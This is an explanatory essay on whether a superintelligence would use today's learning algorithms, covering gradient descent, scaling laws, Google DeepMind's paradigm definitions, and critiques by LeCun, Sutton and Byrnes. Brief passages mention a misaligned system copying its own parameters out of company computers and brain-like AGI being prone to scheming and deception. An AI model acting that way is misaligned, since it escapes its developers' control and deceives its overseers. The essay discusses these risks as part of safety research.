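# Will a future superintelligence use today's learning algorithms, and what follows for the study of current systems?

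## What would it mean for a superintelligence to use today's algorithms?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that is more capable than large organisations of humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the research on making such a system safe studies large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers study LLMs because they already exist, and because many expect much the same methods to produce more powerful systems. How far findings about LLMs apply to a superintelligence depends partly on whether that expectation is right. The expectation is also less clear than it seems, because two AI systems can be alike in some respects and very different in others.

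*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they might win by building a superintelligence first and giving it the problem. The report sets a much lower bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks.

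### The learning algorithm and the trained model

In AI, "algorithm" can mean either the procedure that trains a model or the procedure the trained model follows. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* illustrates the difference with the video game Pac-Man. Programmers set up a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters, which takes in the pixels on the screen and puts out moves. At first the moves are more or less random. The programmers also write a learning algorithm, a procedure that changes the network in response to data or reward. After each batch of games, it adjusts the parameters slightly to make moves that led to high scores more likely. Once the network plays well, the programmers can switch off the learning algorithm and keep the trained model. The model may contain something like a rule for dodging ghosts, but nobody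 wrote that rule, and the programmers may be unable to find it.

The same learning algorithm, run on a different game, produces a different trained model. So a superintelligence could carry out computations that no present model carries out and still have learned them through a present-day learning algorithm. Genewein and colleagues also warn against confusing learning algorithms with trained models when they discuss AIXI, a theoretical agent with the best possible average performance across all computable tasks. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with an LLM's architecture (the plan by which its parts connect) and training procedure together, rather than with a trained LLM.

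A learning algorithm is harder to separate from the model it trains when the system learns while it works. *Against evolution as an analogy* gives the example of an AGI working on a hard question, where what it learns in the first half of the time is essential to its thinking in the second half. People also revise what they know in the middle of a conversation, and would be like amnesiacs if they couldn't. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, does not change its parameters as it answers. It can pick up a pattern from the text in front of it, which researchers call in-context learning, but the essay claims that this kind of learning will not suffice for AGI. If that is right, an AGI would have no finished model that researchers could study separately from its learning algorithm.

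### The current recipe

Today's leading models are trained in several stages, most of which use the same learning algorithm, gradient descent. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the model's error, then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, and η for the size of the step. The rest of the process consists of the developers' choices about which network to start from, what to count as error, and when to stop.

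Today's language models start from a transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017 that lets the model relate each word in a passage to the others. In pretraining, the transformer learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of human writing. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. Suppose the text runs "the kettle began to" and the next word is "whistle". If the model gave "whistle" a probability of 10 per cent, the loss on that word is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If it gave 50 per cent, the loss is about 0.7. Training to lower the average loss over trillions of tokens favors learning grammar, facts, and a fair amount of reasoning, since all of them help the model predict the next token.

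A pretrained model continues text, which makes it a poor assistant, so developers tune it. They first train it on examples of instructions with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model no longer imitates people and the learning algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward can come from human ratings or, for tasks with checkable results, from a program. For example, the model attempts a math problem many times, the program compares each answer with the known one, and the learning algorithm makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. For code, the program runs automatic tests instead of comparing answers.

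Developers then freeze the parameters and put the model to use. They can still improve its answers without changing the parameters, by using more computation on each one. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or produce several candidate answers from which it or another program selects. It may also look things up and use other software.

Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the stages after pretraining, which often use synthetic reinforcement-learning tasks and carefully chosen data, have started to match and even exceed pretraining in the amount of computation they use. A few years earlier, "predict human text, then polish" was a roughly accurate description of the recipe. Because "today's algorithms" keep changing, anyone who claims they will persist has to specify which parts will.

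### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, cites a projection of a 2030 training run using 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. That puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵. The paper also cites an estimate that the compute of the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024.

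Scaling laws connect this quantity to results. They are fitted formulas that relate loss or performance to compute, data or model size. In the best-known case, summarised by Shah and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained many language models of different sizes and found that loss fell smoothly, with trends spanning six orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by roughly the same proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) revised the numbers and showed that developers could train more capable models with the same compute by balancing model size and data better. Developers can fit such a curve to small models and extend it to estimate a large model's loss before training it.

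Scaling laws have two limits that matter for any argument about superintelligence. They predict loss best, and predicting particular abilities from loss requires separate evidence. They also describe only the method that produced the data points. A curve fitted to transformers trained on text doesn't predict the loss of a different learning algorithm, which will have its own curve.

Forecasters often use effective compute, which can hide a change of method. It multiplies the growth in hardware and spending by the growth in algorithmic efficiency, the compute saved by better methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Shah and colleagues cite one estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold saving each year. Anyone who extrapolates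 effective compute therefore assumes a steady supply of new ideas. Most of these will be small refinements to existing methods, but the calculation also allows for larger changes.

### Degrees of resemblance

On the strictest reading of "the same algorithms", a superintelligence would use both today's architecture and today's training recipe. It would be a larger transformer, pretrained on human data, fine-tuned, and then frozen. But engineers might keep only one of the two. They might keep the transformer but train it on reward from the start, with no pretraining on text. Or they might apply the same training stages to a different network, such as Mamba, whose compute grows in proportion to the length of a text, while a transformer's grows with the square of the length.

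A superintelligence would resemble today's systems more loosely if it were any neural network trained by gradient descent. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, fits this description but otherwise has little in common with an LLM. It learned by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, and chose its moves by searching through possible continuations.

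An even looser standard is that the superintelligence belongs to the same broad paradigm, which includes any approach that turns large amounts of compute and data into ability through learning and search. A network of spiking neurons, which signal in brief pulses as brain cells do, would count if it grew more capable with more compute and experience, even if its connections changed by some rule other than gradient descent.

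In the loosest sense, a superintelligence would share only general principles of learning with today's systems. *Against evolution as an analogy* gives examples: things seen before are likely to be seen again, things are often composed of other things, and things tend to be localised in time and space. Presumably any system that learns well in this world, including the human brain, exploits regularities like these. Resemblance at this level is therefore almost certain, but because such different systems share it, it gives little idea of how a superintelligence would behave.

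These differences matter to a safety researcher because some methods apply only if future systems closely resemble today's, while others require less similarity. A tool that reads a transformer's internal activity may work only if the architecture stays the same. An argument about what a learner does when its reward is slightly wrong may apply to any system that learns from reward.

### Two definitions from Google DeepMind

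Shah and colleagues assume in their April 2025 safety plan that frontier systems will keep coming from the current paradigm, which they define broadly by three ideas: the scaling up of compute and data, the central role of learning and search in turning these into ability, and algorithmic innovations that make the process more efficient. This definition includes LLMs and AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which combined deep reinforcement learning with search. It also covers tools and the software that turns a language model into an agent, a system that pursues a task through many steps. It would exclude, for example, systems that make minimal use of learning, such as the hand-written expert systems of earlier decades, and emulations of people made by uploading their minds.

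Genewein and colleagues define the current AI paradigm much more narrowly, as the combination of large transformers, pretraining on human data, several stages of tuning, frozen parameters, and extra computation at the time of use. They divide possible departures from it into evolutions and paradigm shifts. Evolutions are topics that already have a large and active research community working with frontier models. Their examples include continual learning (in which the parameters keep changing while the system is in use), better working memory, and training for robust decisions in interactive environments. Paradigm shifts are more dramatic, "such as completely novel architectures or optimization procedures", and much harder to predict.

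The two definitions serve different purposes. They shouldn't be read as the positions of opposing camps, since Samuel Albanie, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote both documents. Shah and colleagues wanted safety measures that a company could put in place at any moment, and needed to say what kind of event would overturn the plan. *From AGI to ASI* is concerned with forecasting, where it is useful to distinguish foreseeable changes from unforeseeable ones.

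One case for comparing the two definitions is a network that is not a transformer and that learns continually from experience. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this network clearly continues the current paradigm. It learns, it presumably improves with compute and data, and a new network is the sort of algorithmic innovation that their third idea covers.

Under the 2026 definition, the answer depends on details that the one-line description leaves open, because two systems that fit the description can be classified differently. One might be a Mamba network, pretrained on text by gradient descent, that keeps updating its parameters as it works. Genewein and colleagues discuss Mamba among the evolutions and count continual learning as one too, so this system is an evolution on both counts. The other might use a newly invented kind of network, learn from reward from the start without ever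 imitating human text, and change its parameters by a procedure nobody uses at present. Genewein and colleagues classify completely novel architectures and novel optimisation procedures as shifts, and they list pretraining by reinforcement learning among their examples of where a shift might lead.

The boundary between evolution and shift depends partly on how many people are working on an idea and at what scale, so an algorithm could cross it by becoming popular, even if its code stayed the same. World models, internal representations that let a system simulate the results of its actions, appear on both sides, with explicit ones among the possible shifts and robust internal ones among the evolutions. Other writers draw the boundary differently. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) classes search at the time of use as a paradigm shift, although *From AGI to ASI* treats simple forms of it as part of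 the present paradigm. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has named continual learning as the kind of thing he means by the "one or two more big breakthroughs" that AGI may need, in remarks that *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes. The lead author's own treatment may also have changed. Genewein's follow-up essay, *What comes after AGI?* (2026), again lists paradigm shifts as a separate pathway. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian news report on the essay, he mentions weak continual learning under that heading and says that researchers disagree on whether existing architectures can overcome such limits or whether something fundamentally new is needed.

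The dispute over whether "current methods" lead to superintelligence is partly about what the phrase means. The narrow claim, that today's recipe will suffice unchanged, has few defenders at Google DeepMind. Genewein and colleagues describe a relatively broad consensus that the recipe won't suffice even for human-level AGI, and they expect some of the evolutions to be necessary. The broader claim, which Shah and colleagues defend at length, is much easier to believe, but it implies less, because a system could continue their paradigm and still differ from an LLM in ways that matter for safety.

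In their own plan, they set aside the risk that a system's goals drift as it forms new concepts while reasoning. They do so partly on the grounds that current architectures give up some capacity for long sequential reasoning in order to train efficiently in parallel, so reasoning powerful enough to cause such drift may not arise "without significant architectural innovation". Such an innovation would still fit within the paradigm as they define it. They also plan for a system less capable than a superintelligence, one that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later research. One therefore cannot simply read their assumption of continuity as a prediction about which algorithms a superintelligence will use.

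### Three changes between here and there

Three kinds of change may separate today's systems from a superintelligence: more compute, a different learning algorithm, and more power to act.

More compute could mean larger models, longer training, longer reasoning on each question, or more copies. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than now, and find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence, even if no single copy were better than a person. Such a superintelligence would need no learning algorithms beyond those that produced the human-level system. Compute is also the easiest of the three changes to study in advance, because forecasters can extrapolate from past growth. Genewein and colleagues think paradigm shifts are close to impossible to predict.

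A different algorithm could come from human researchers or from AI systems that do research. Shah and colleagues expect that, for the foreseeable future, such systems will do much the same kinds of research as people, and do not expect them to edit their own parameters. An automated researcher could still propose a new architecture, as a human researcher might. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems faster, is therefore mainly a way for the other three kinds of change to happen sooner, rather than a fourth kind.

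A system can gain more power to act without any new learning. If a trained model that can only converse is given network-scanning tools, its parameters and loss stay the same. But Shah and colleagues point out that a misaligned system (one that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent) could then more easily copy its own parameters out of the company's computers. A robot body would also give a system more power to act, as would wide deployment, since people find it harder to oversee a system that is acting in many places at once. Large groups of cooperating agents, another of the routes that Genewein and colleagues describe, combine this kind of change with the first, because there are more copies and together they can do more.

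The three are likely to occur together. If a new learning algorithm made agents much more reliable, companies would have reason to run more of them and trust them with more tools. A researcher who then saw the new agents behave worse than the old ones would have three possible explanations, and an experiment that varied only the size of an LLM would test only one of them.

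## Why do many researchers assume that current methods will continue?

Most people who work on AI safety seem to plan as if a superintelligence will learn in roughly the way today's language models do. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who disagrees, guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that they make up more than 95 per cent of the field, though he cites no survey. He adds that many of them readily agree, if asked directly, that the algorithms might change, but answer every other question about the future of AI as though they won't. Still, there are serious arguments for the assumption, and it is older than today's language models.

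### From a possibility to a default

In 2016, before the transformer existed, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described what he called prosaic AGI, a system that can replicate human behaviour but was built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He took this possibility seriously because, over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of compute and data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required people to understand "how to think". He thought developers would most likely use reinforcement learning to take such a system past human level.

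He put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10 per cent. That is low for a default assumption, but it was enough for his argument that alignment researchers already had a concrete case to work on. He also expected any other kind of AGI to have many of the same problems as prosaic AGI.

Six years later, Ajeya Cotra made a more specific assumption in *Without specific countermeasures*. She imagined a company that trains one large neural network by a method she calls human feedback on diverse tasks. The network learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what a person would do at a computer. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve math puzzles, play games, write software and give business advice, with rewards from human judges or automatic scores. Cotra assumes that this method "scales far", meaning that the company can build a system that does frontier science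 by itself, and then still more powerful ones, by changing only the size of the model and the nature of the tasks.

Cotra called this plausible but said she would not defend it. She thought it more likely that progress would be slower, that several specialised models would divide the work, and that companies would keep training these models for years while they worked. She chose the simpler story partly because it needed no new technique. A team with the right untrained network, enough compute and enough money for human labour could have started at once. Her stages fairly closely match those developers now use, which is some evidence for continuity.

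Christiano and Cotra mainly asked what would follow if current methods turned out to be enough. Their essays offer little argument that these methods will be enough.

### Google DeepMind's six claims

Shah and colleagues argue in their 2025 safety plan that the current paradigm, which they define broadly, is the most plausible route to highly capable AI in the foreseeable future. They say this could be false if progress within the paradigm nearly stops before AI becomes capable of severe harm, or if a new paradigm replaces it. They make three claims against the first possibility and three more against the second.

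They first argue from history that growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven long-run progress. Besides the scaling laws, they cite the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who concluded in 2019 that general methods that exploit computation had proved the most effective by a large margin over the previous seventy years. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, learning and search eventually beat systems that relied on specialised human knowledge. Better algorithms also helped, and by 2019 researchers needed 44 times fewer operations to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. When Andrej Karpathy used modern methods to rebuild a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, he cut its error rate by 60 per cent.

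I see no reason to doubt this history, but it covers several different methods. Neither AlexNet nor the programs that won at Go were transformers. Researchers changed methods but kept using more compute for learning and search.

The next claim is that these inputs can plausibly keep growing at their historical rates until 2030. Here Shah and colleagues rely on Sevilla and colleagues (2024), who asked whether anything would block a training run with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. They looked at four possible obstacles:

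- Electricity, where a run of that size would need data-centre campuses of one to five gigawatts.
- Chips, where they projected enough capacity to give a single run the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a leading Nvidia processor.
- Data, where they counted on more online text and on large stores of images, audio and video.
- Latency, the minimum time that each pass through a deep network takes, which limits how much training fits into a given period.

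They concluded that none of the four would necessarily stop the trend by 2030. Developers would still have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Shah and colleagues think they plausibly would, since wages make up more than half of the world's output and the reward for automating work is therefore large. They also point out that training compute has grown faster than mobile-phone adoption or human genome sequencing did at their fastest. This shows how much momentum the paradigm has, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that the growth will last.

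They give the shortest defence to their claim that further growth will keep producing more capable systems. The paradigm has long turned inputs into ability, and they would be surprised if it stopped. They call the support for this claim reasonable, "though with some uncertainty".

Researchers who expect current methods to continue argue that these methods have a large head start in money and skills over any new paradigm. The cost of training frontier systems grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, and Nvidia grew roughly thirtyfold in five years by selling the chips used for AI. In 2023 the online education company Coursera counted 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses, and most of the people who learn these skills will presumably use them on the methods they studied.

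Shah and colleagues also claim that, as long as the current paradigm keeps producing results, few investors will want to fund anything else. An unproven alternative is riskier and takes longer to pay off, and if it succeeded it could make existing data centres less valuable. They concede that a cheaper method becomes more attractive if frontier training keeps getting more expensive, but they still expect the current paradigm to get the vast majority of the money.

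Finally, they claim that no mature alternative is nearly as promising, and say they know of no early-stage one that looks nearly competitive. They admit that this is not decisive, because science has gone through many paradigm shifts and they can't claim to know everything that AI researchers are working on.

This evidence extends to about 2030. Shah and colleagues expect the current paradigm to continue beyond that, but they say they can make reasonably informed estimates only over about five years. If superintelligence takes longer, their argument gives some reason to expect current methods to continue in the next few years, but much less reason to expect them to still be in use when superintelligence arrives.

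They acknowledge what would follow if they are wrong. If progress under the current paradigm stalls, much of their research loses its relevance, but much of the danger also goes away, because AI stops improving before it can do the worst harm. If a new paradigm takes over, the danger remains, many of their plans would "no longer be appropriate", and they would have to rethink their approach fundamentally. So one can accept that a shift is the less likely outcome and still think it deserves a good deal of attention.

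### Would somebody have found it already?

Another argument, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that a much better way to build AI would be worth a fortune, so if one existed, somebody would probably have found it already. Companies and academics have searched hard, and when many people search for something valuable, they usually find it in stages, each a modest improvement on the last.

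Byrnes concedes that when a technology could be extremely profitable, people rarely discover a massive new capability that they could have had many years earlier. But he gives some exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

The suitcase and the bat are weak analogies for AI, because the search for better AI methods has been far larger and better funded. Byrnes's mathematical example is stronger. Whoever proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, will win a million dollars and lasting fame, yet nobody has done it. A million dollars is far less than companies spend on AI, but Byrnes answers that even billions might not have been enough, and that a proof can be elegant in hindsight and still take enormous work to discover. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to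 tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others developed a fairly simple framework.

Despite these examples, I think the market argument is still a reason to doubt that easy discoveries remain. If a small change to a transformer made it a hundred times more efficient at the scales where companies already run experiments, somebody would probably have noticed. The argument is much weaker against ideas that are hard to find or whose advantage doesn't show up in experiments people can afford.

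The argument is also hard to combine with the claims about money and incentives. It is strongest if many capable people are looking for alternatives. But Shah and colleagues expect the vast majority of investment to go to the current paradigm, and if they are right, the absence of a rival partly reflects how few people have looked. A defender of continuity can say that rivals are unlikely to exist because the search has been thorough, or that they are unlikely to win because hardly anyone is funding them, but relying more on one of these reasons weakens the other.

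### What the capability record shows

Predictions in 2024 that AI progress was about to stall were wrong about at least the next two years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. On this index, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

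The pace increased, however, after OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Among earlier and contemporary models that did not reason in this way, it rose by about 6 points a year. Epoch's line for the non-reasoning models, extended to June 2026, reaches only about 144. The actual record exceeds that by more than the gap between GPT-4 and o1, one of the first reasoning models.

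Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same break in four measures: the index itself, a set of math benchmarks, a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML V2, and the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on each measure and compared how well the curves predicted the later data. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

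For three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. This may be because it gives models only five attempts at each puzzle and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't trained for. Another possible reason is that Epoch had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

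Current methods continued in the broad sense, since reasoning models still learn by gradient descent and Cotra's 2022 story already included reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. But someone who assumed in early 2024 that developers would only apply more compute to the existing methods would probably have forecast too little progress. Epoch can't say exactly which change was responsible for the extra progress, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more computation per answer within the same few months.

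The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and math, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch warns that progress may not have accelerated on tasks that are harder to check. The index also has no score that corresponds to superintelligence, so nobody can work out from a steady gain of 14 points a year how much further there is to go.

### Transformers, hybrids and a bet

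The architecture has changed less than the training. Researchers have tried for years to replace the transformer's attention mechanism, which requires a lot of computation on long texts. The essayist Gwern, who compiled a list of these attempts, concluded in mid-2023 that none had displaced standard transformers in more than a few niches.

Little had changed two years later. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* describes models based on the original transformer as still the state of the art for text and code. His examples run to the autumn of 2025 and include open models such as DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. He puts GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 in the same category, although their developers do not publish full designs. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed the alternatives and asked when and where they might surpass pure transformers. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed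 by Hand* reports that the survey found the top ten models on major benchmarks were all transformers.

But transformers are changing. Many are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept attention in its V3.2 model but made it sparse. *The Post-Transformer Era* explains that the model learns which earlier tokens it can ignore. Other developers build hybrids, in which some layers use attention and others use a mechanism that needs less computation. Dubach gives Jamba and Qwen3-Next as examples already in production.

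Ai2, a non-profit research institute, built two models with seven billion parameters each, a transformer called Olmo 3 and a hybrid called Olmo Hybrid. It matched their data and training recipe closely, so differences between them come mostly from the architecture. Ai2's researchers say that hybrids can match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks. Frontier models are much larger, so this doesn't settle which design would work better at that scale. But it does show that a developer can replace much of the architecture and keep nearly everything else.

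Two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public bet on the subject. They had made it by October 2022, when it was listed in the notes to the CS224U podcast's episode with Rush. *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on Manifold that mirrors the bet, states the proposition that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the state of the art on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing.

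In April 2026, traders on Manifold put the chance of this at 64 per cent. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 98 per cent for almost the same question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). I wouldn't read much into either number, because only 19 people had contributed to the Metaculus forecast, and Manifold's prices can reflect doubts about how the result will be judged as well as doubts about the technology.

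Deciding which models count could be awkward. One Manifold trader says Rush told them that he would count mixtures of experts as long as the experts are transformers. Another asked about hybrids like Jamba and got only a fellow trader's opinion. A smaller Manifold market on a similar question, *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, has rules meant to avoid this problem. They list the parts a model must have, including multi-head self-attention, and the modifications it may have.

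Even a clear win for the transformer would be evidence only about architecture. If a company trained a transformer from scratch on reward, with no human text, and it beat everything else, the proposition would come true even though most current methods had been replaced. One trader who had bet against the transformer sold their position because they had come to expect that researchers would largely give up on new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. Some people close to the technology still expect a new architecture eventually. Dubach quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, betting that there is one to find that will be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", the networks that transformers displaced.

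### How much does the broad definition contribute?

Shah and colleagues' definition suggests that a rival to current methods must be as different from today's systems as an expert system or an uploaded mind, which makes it easy to conclude that no mature rivals exist. Genewein and colleagues use a narrow definition, under which rivals to parts of the current approach are easy to name, and some are already in commercial use.

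The broad definition also makes the claims about inputs easier to support, since better algorithms count as an input. If a procedure that needed a hundredth of the compute replaced gradient descent next year, forecasters would record a huge gain in algorithmic efficiency, and the claim that efficiency drives progress would look stronger. But safety tools that depended on gradient descent might no longer work.

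The argument that current methods have a head start in money and skills depends less on definitions. Data centres built around Nvidia chips are an obstacle to any method that can't use them. But those data centres can train a hybrid or run a new reinforcement-learning procedure about as easily as they train today's models, and the same engineers can do the work. The investment therefore favours neural networks in general much more than it favours current training methods. It also gives either one little advantage over a method that needs hardly any hardware.

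Byrnes expects such a method. He thinks that superintelligence will come from what he calls brain-like AGI, and guesses that a single consumer gaming processor could train a human-level version from scratch. He regards it as a different paradigm, much more prone to scheming and deception than language models are. It would still be a learning system, though, and Shah and colleagues might well count its invention as one more algorithmic innovation. It differs from their definition mainly in how little compute it would need, since they treat the scaling of compute as central. If they did count it, their assumption would still hold after brain-like AGI arrived, but plans they had designed around language models might no longer work.

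## Why do others expect a different algorithm?

Some researchers expect a different algorithm because they think current methods lack abilities a superintelligence would need. Others take the human brain as proof that a much better way of learning exists. A third argument, which doesn't depend on any flaw in current methods, is that once AI systems do AI research, they may replace the algorithms that produced them. Researchers who expect a different algorithm rarely claim to have one that already beats a large language model.

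### LeCun and the limits of text

Yann LeCun told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence”*, 2026). LeCun developed an influential neural network for processing images in the late 1980s and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), has raised $1.03 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

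Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con*, a Vietnamese news article, gives the figures for a data comparison that is part of LeCun's case. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, which is 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and visual information reaches the brain at roughly two megabytes a second, which comes to around 100 terabytes. So the child has taken in at least as much data as the model, and hardly any of it was writing. LeCun thinks that children learn about space, physical laws and cause and effect from this visual data, and that text leaves most of it out.

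But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, while a textbook packs centuries of discoveries into a few megabytes. Children born blind receive none of those 100 terabytes and still learn to talk and reason. And a developer who thinks text is too narrow can train a transformer on video. The comparison gives developers a reason to use other data, but it doesn't show that they need a different algorithm.

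LeCun has a better argument about what a model should predict. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) describes data from cameras and other sensors as continuous, noisy and largely unpredictable, and claims that generative models, which try to predict the data itself, don't work well on it. For example, if a camera films a ball rolling past a tree on a windy day, a model that predicts the next frame pixel by pixel has to guess the position of every leaf, even though the leaves are unpredictable and don't affect the ball.

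LeCun's alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. In its simplest form, a network called an encoder, E, turns the present frame x and a later frame y into two short lists of numbers. Another network, the predictor P, predicts the later list from the earlier one. Training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the actual one, ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖². Because the model never has to reproduce the pixels, the encoder can drop the leaves and keep the ball. Designers have to prevent the encoder from giving the same list for every frame, which would make the prediction perfect but useless.

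AMI wants to build world models of this kind into systems that also have persistent memory and can plan complex actions, according to Fortune (2025). Such a system could predict the results of several actions and choose the one that best serves its objective. LeCun listed much the same features while he was still at Meta, in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

AMI could succeed, though, without replacing the learning algorithm. A JEPA is a neural network, gradient descent can train it, and its encoder can be a transformer. LeCun mainly rejects training a model to predict the next token. One can agree with him about that and still expect gradient descent to train a superintelligence.

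### Imitation and experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, are doubtful about human data in general. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many tasks but is unlikely to take it past human level in important ones. A system that had learned to reason from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get further, either system would have had to make predictions, act on them and learn from the results.

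"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that learn from a long stream of their own experience. Rewards would come from measurable results, such as a student's exam marks or a person's resting heart rate, instead of a judge's opinion of whether the agent's advice sounds good.

Shah and colleagues cite Sutton's 2019 essay in support of the current paradigm, but in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton suggested that systems that learn from experience could overtake language models. His reason was that language models get much of their ability from human knowledge, in the form of text, and earlier systems built on human knowledge were overtaken too.

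Genewein and colleagues qualify the argument of Sutton's essay. If intelligence is largely search, more compute should produce more intelligence, but naive search fails in nearly every serious domain, including chess, even when given more compute. Progress came from searching more efficiently, for example by using a learned estimate of a position's value to ignore most continuations. More compute may therefore help little until somebody improves the algorithm.

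Developers have already moved partway towards what Silver and Sutton want. When a model earns a reward for a correct answer to a math problem, the reward doesn't depend on whether any person would have solved it the same way. Much of a model's training now happens after pretraining, so the limits of imitation may not limit what current training methods can achieve.

Imitation can still limit what reinforcement learning finds. A model has to produce a good solution before the algorithm can reinforce it, and a pretrained model's chance of doing so depends heavily on the human text it was trained on. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts give a 63 per cent chance. When p is one in a billion, they give about one chance in a million, and the model will almost certainly learn nothing.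 Developers can raise p by first training the model on easier problems that lead up to the hard one, if they know which problems those are.

### New mathematics as a test

Mathematics offers a fairly clean test of the supposed ceiling, since a proof that no person had found can't be a copy of one. Genewein and colleagues list several results that AI systems produced in 2026:

- A proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time.
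- Hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI in a single batch.
- A proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.
- Candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long any computer must take on certain logic problems.

Some of these results are much better checked than others. The proposed proof of Aaronson–Ambainis and many of the manuscripts exist in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This nearly eliminates errors of reasoning, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the intended conjecture, because a slip in a definition can make a hard theorem easy. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are only candidates, and they deserve particular caution because many results in computer science assume the hypothesis is true. For most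 of the list, Genewein and colleagues cite the AI companies' own documents. When OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts in October 2026, it warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

If many of the results hold up, they show that a system that starts from human text can go beyond it. Silver and Sutton don't deny this. One of their own examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with around 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. A proof checker supplies the kind of reward they ask for, one that depends on what is true rather than on what a person thinks of the answer.

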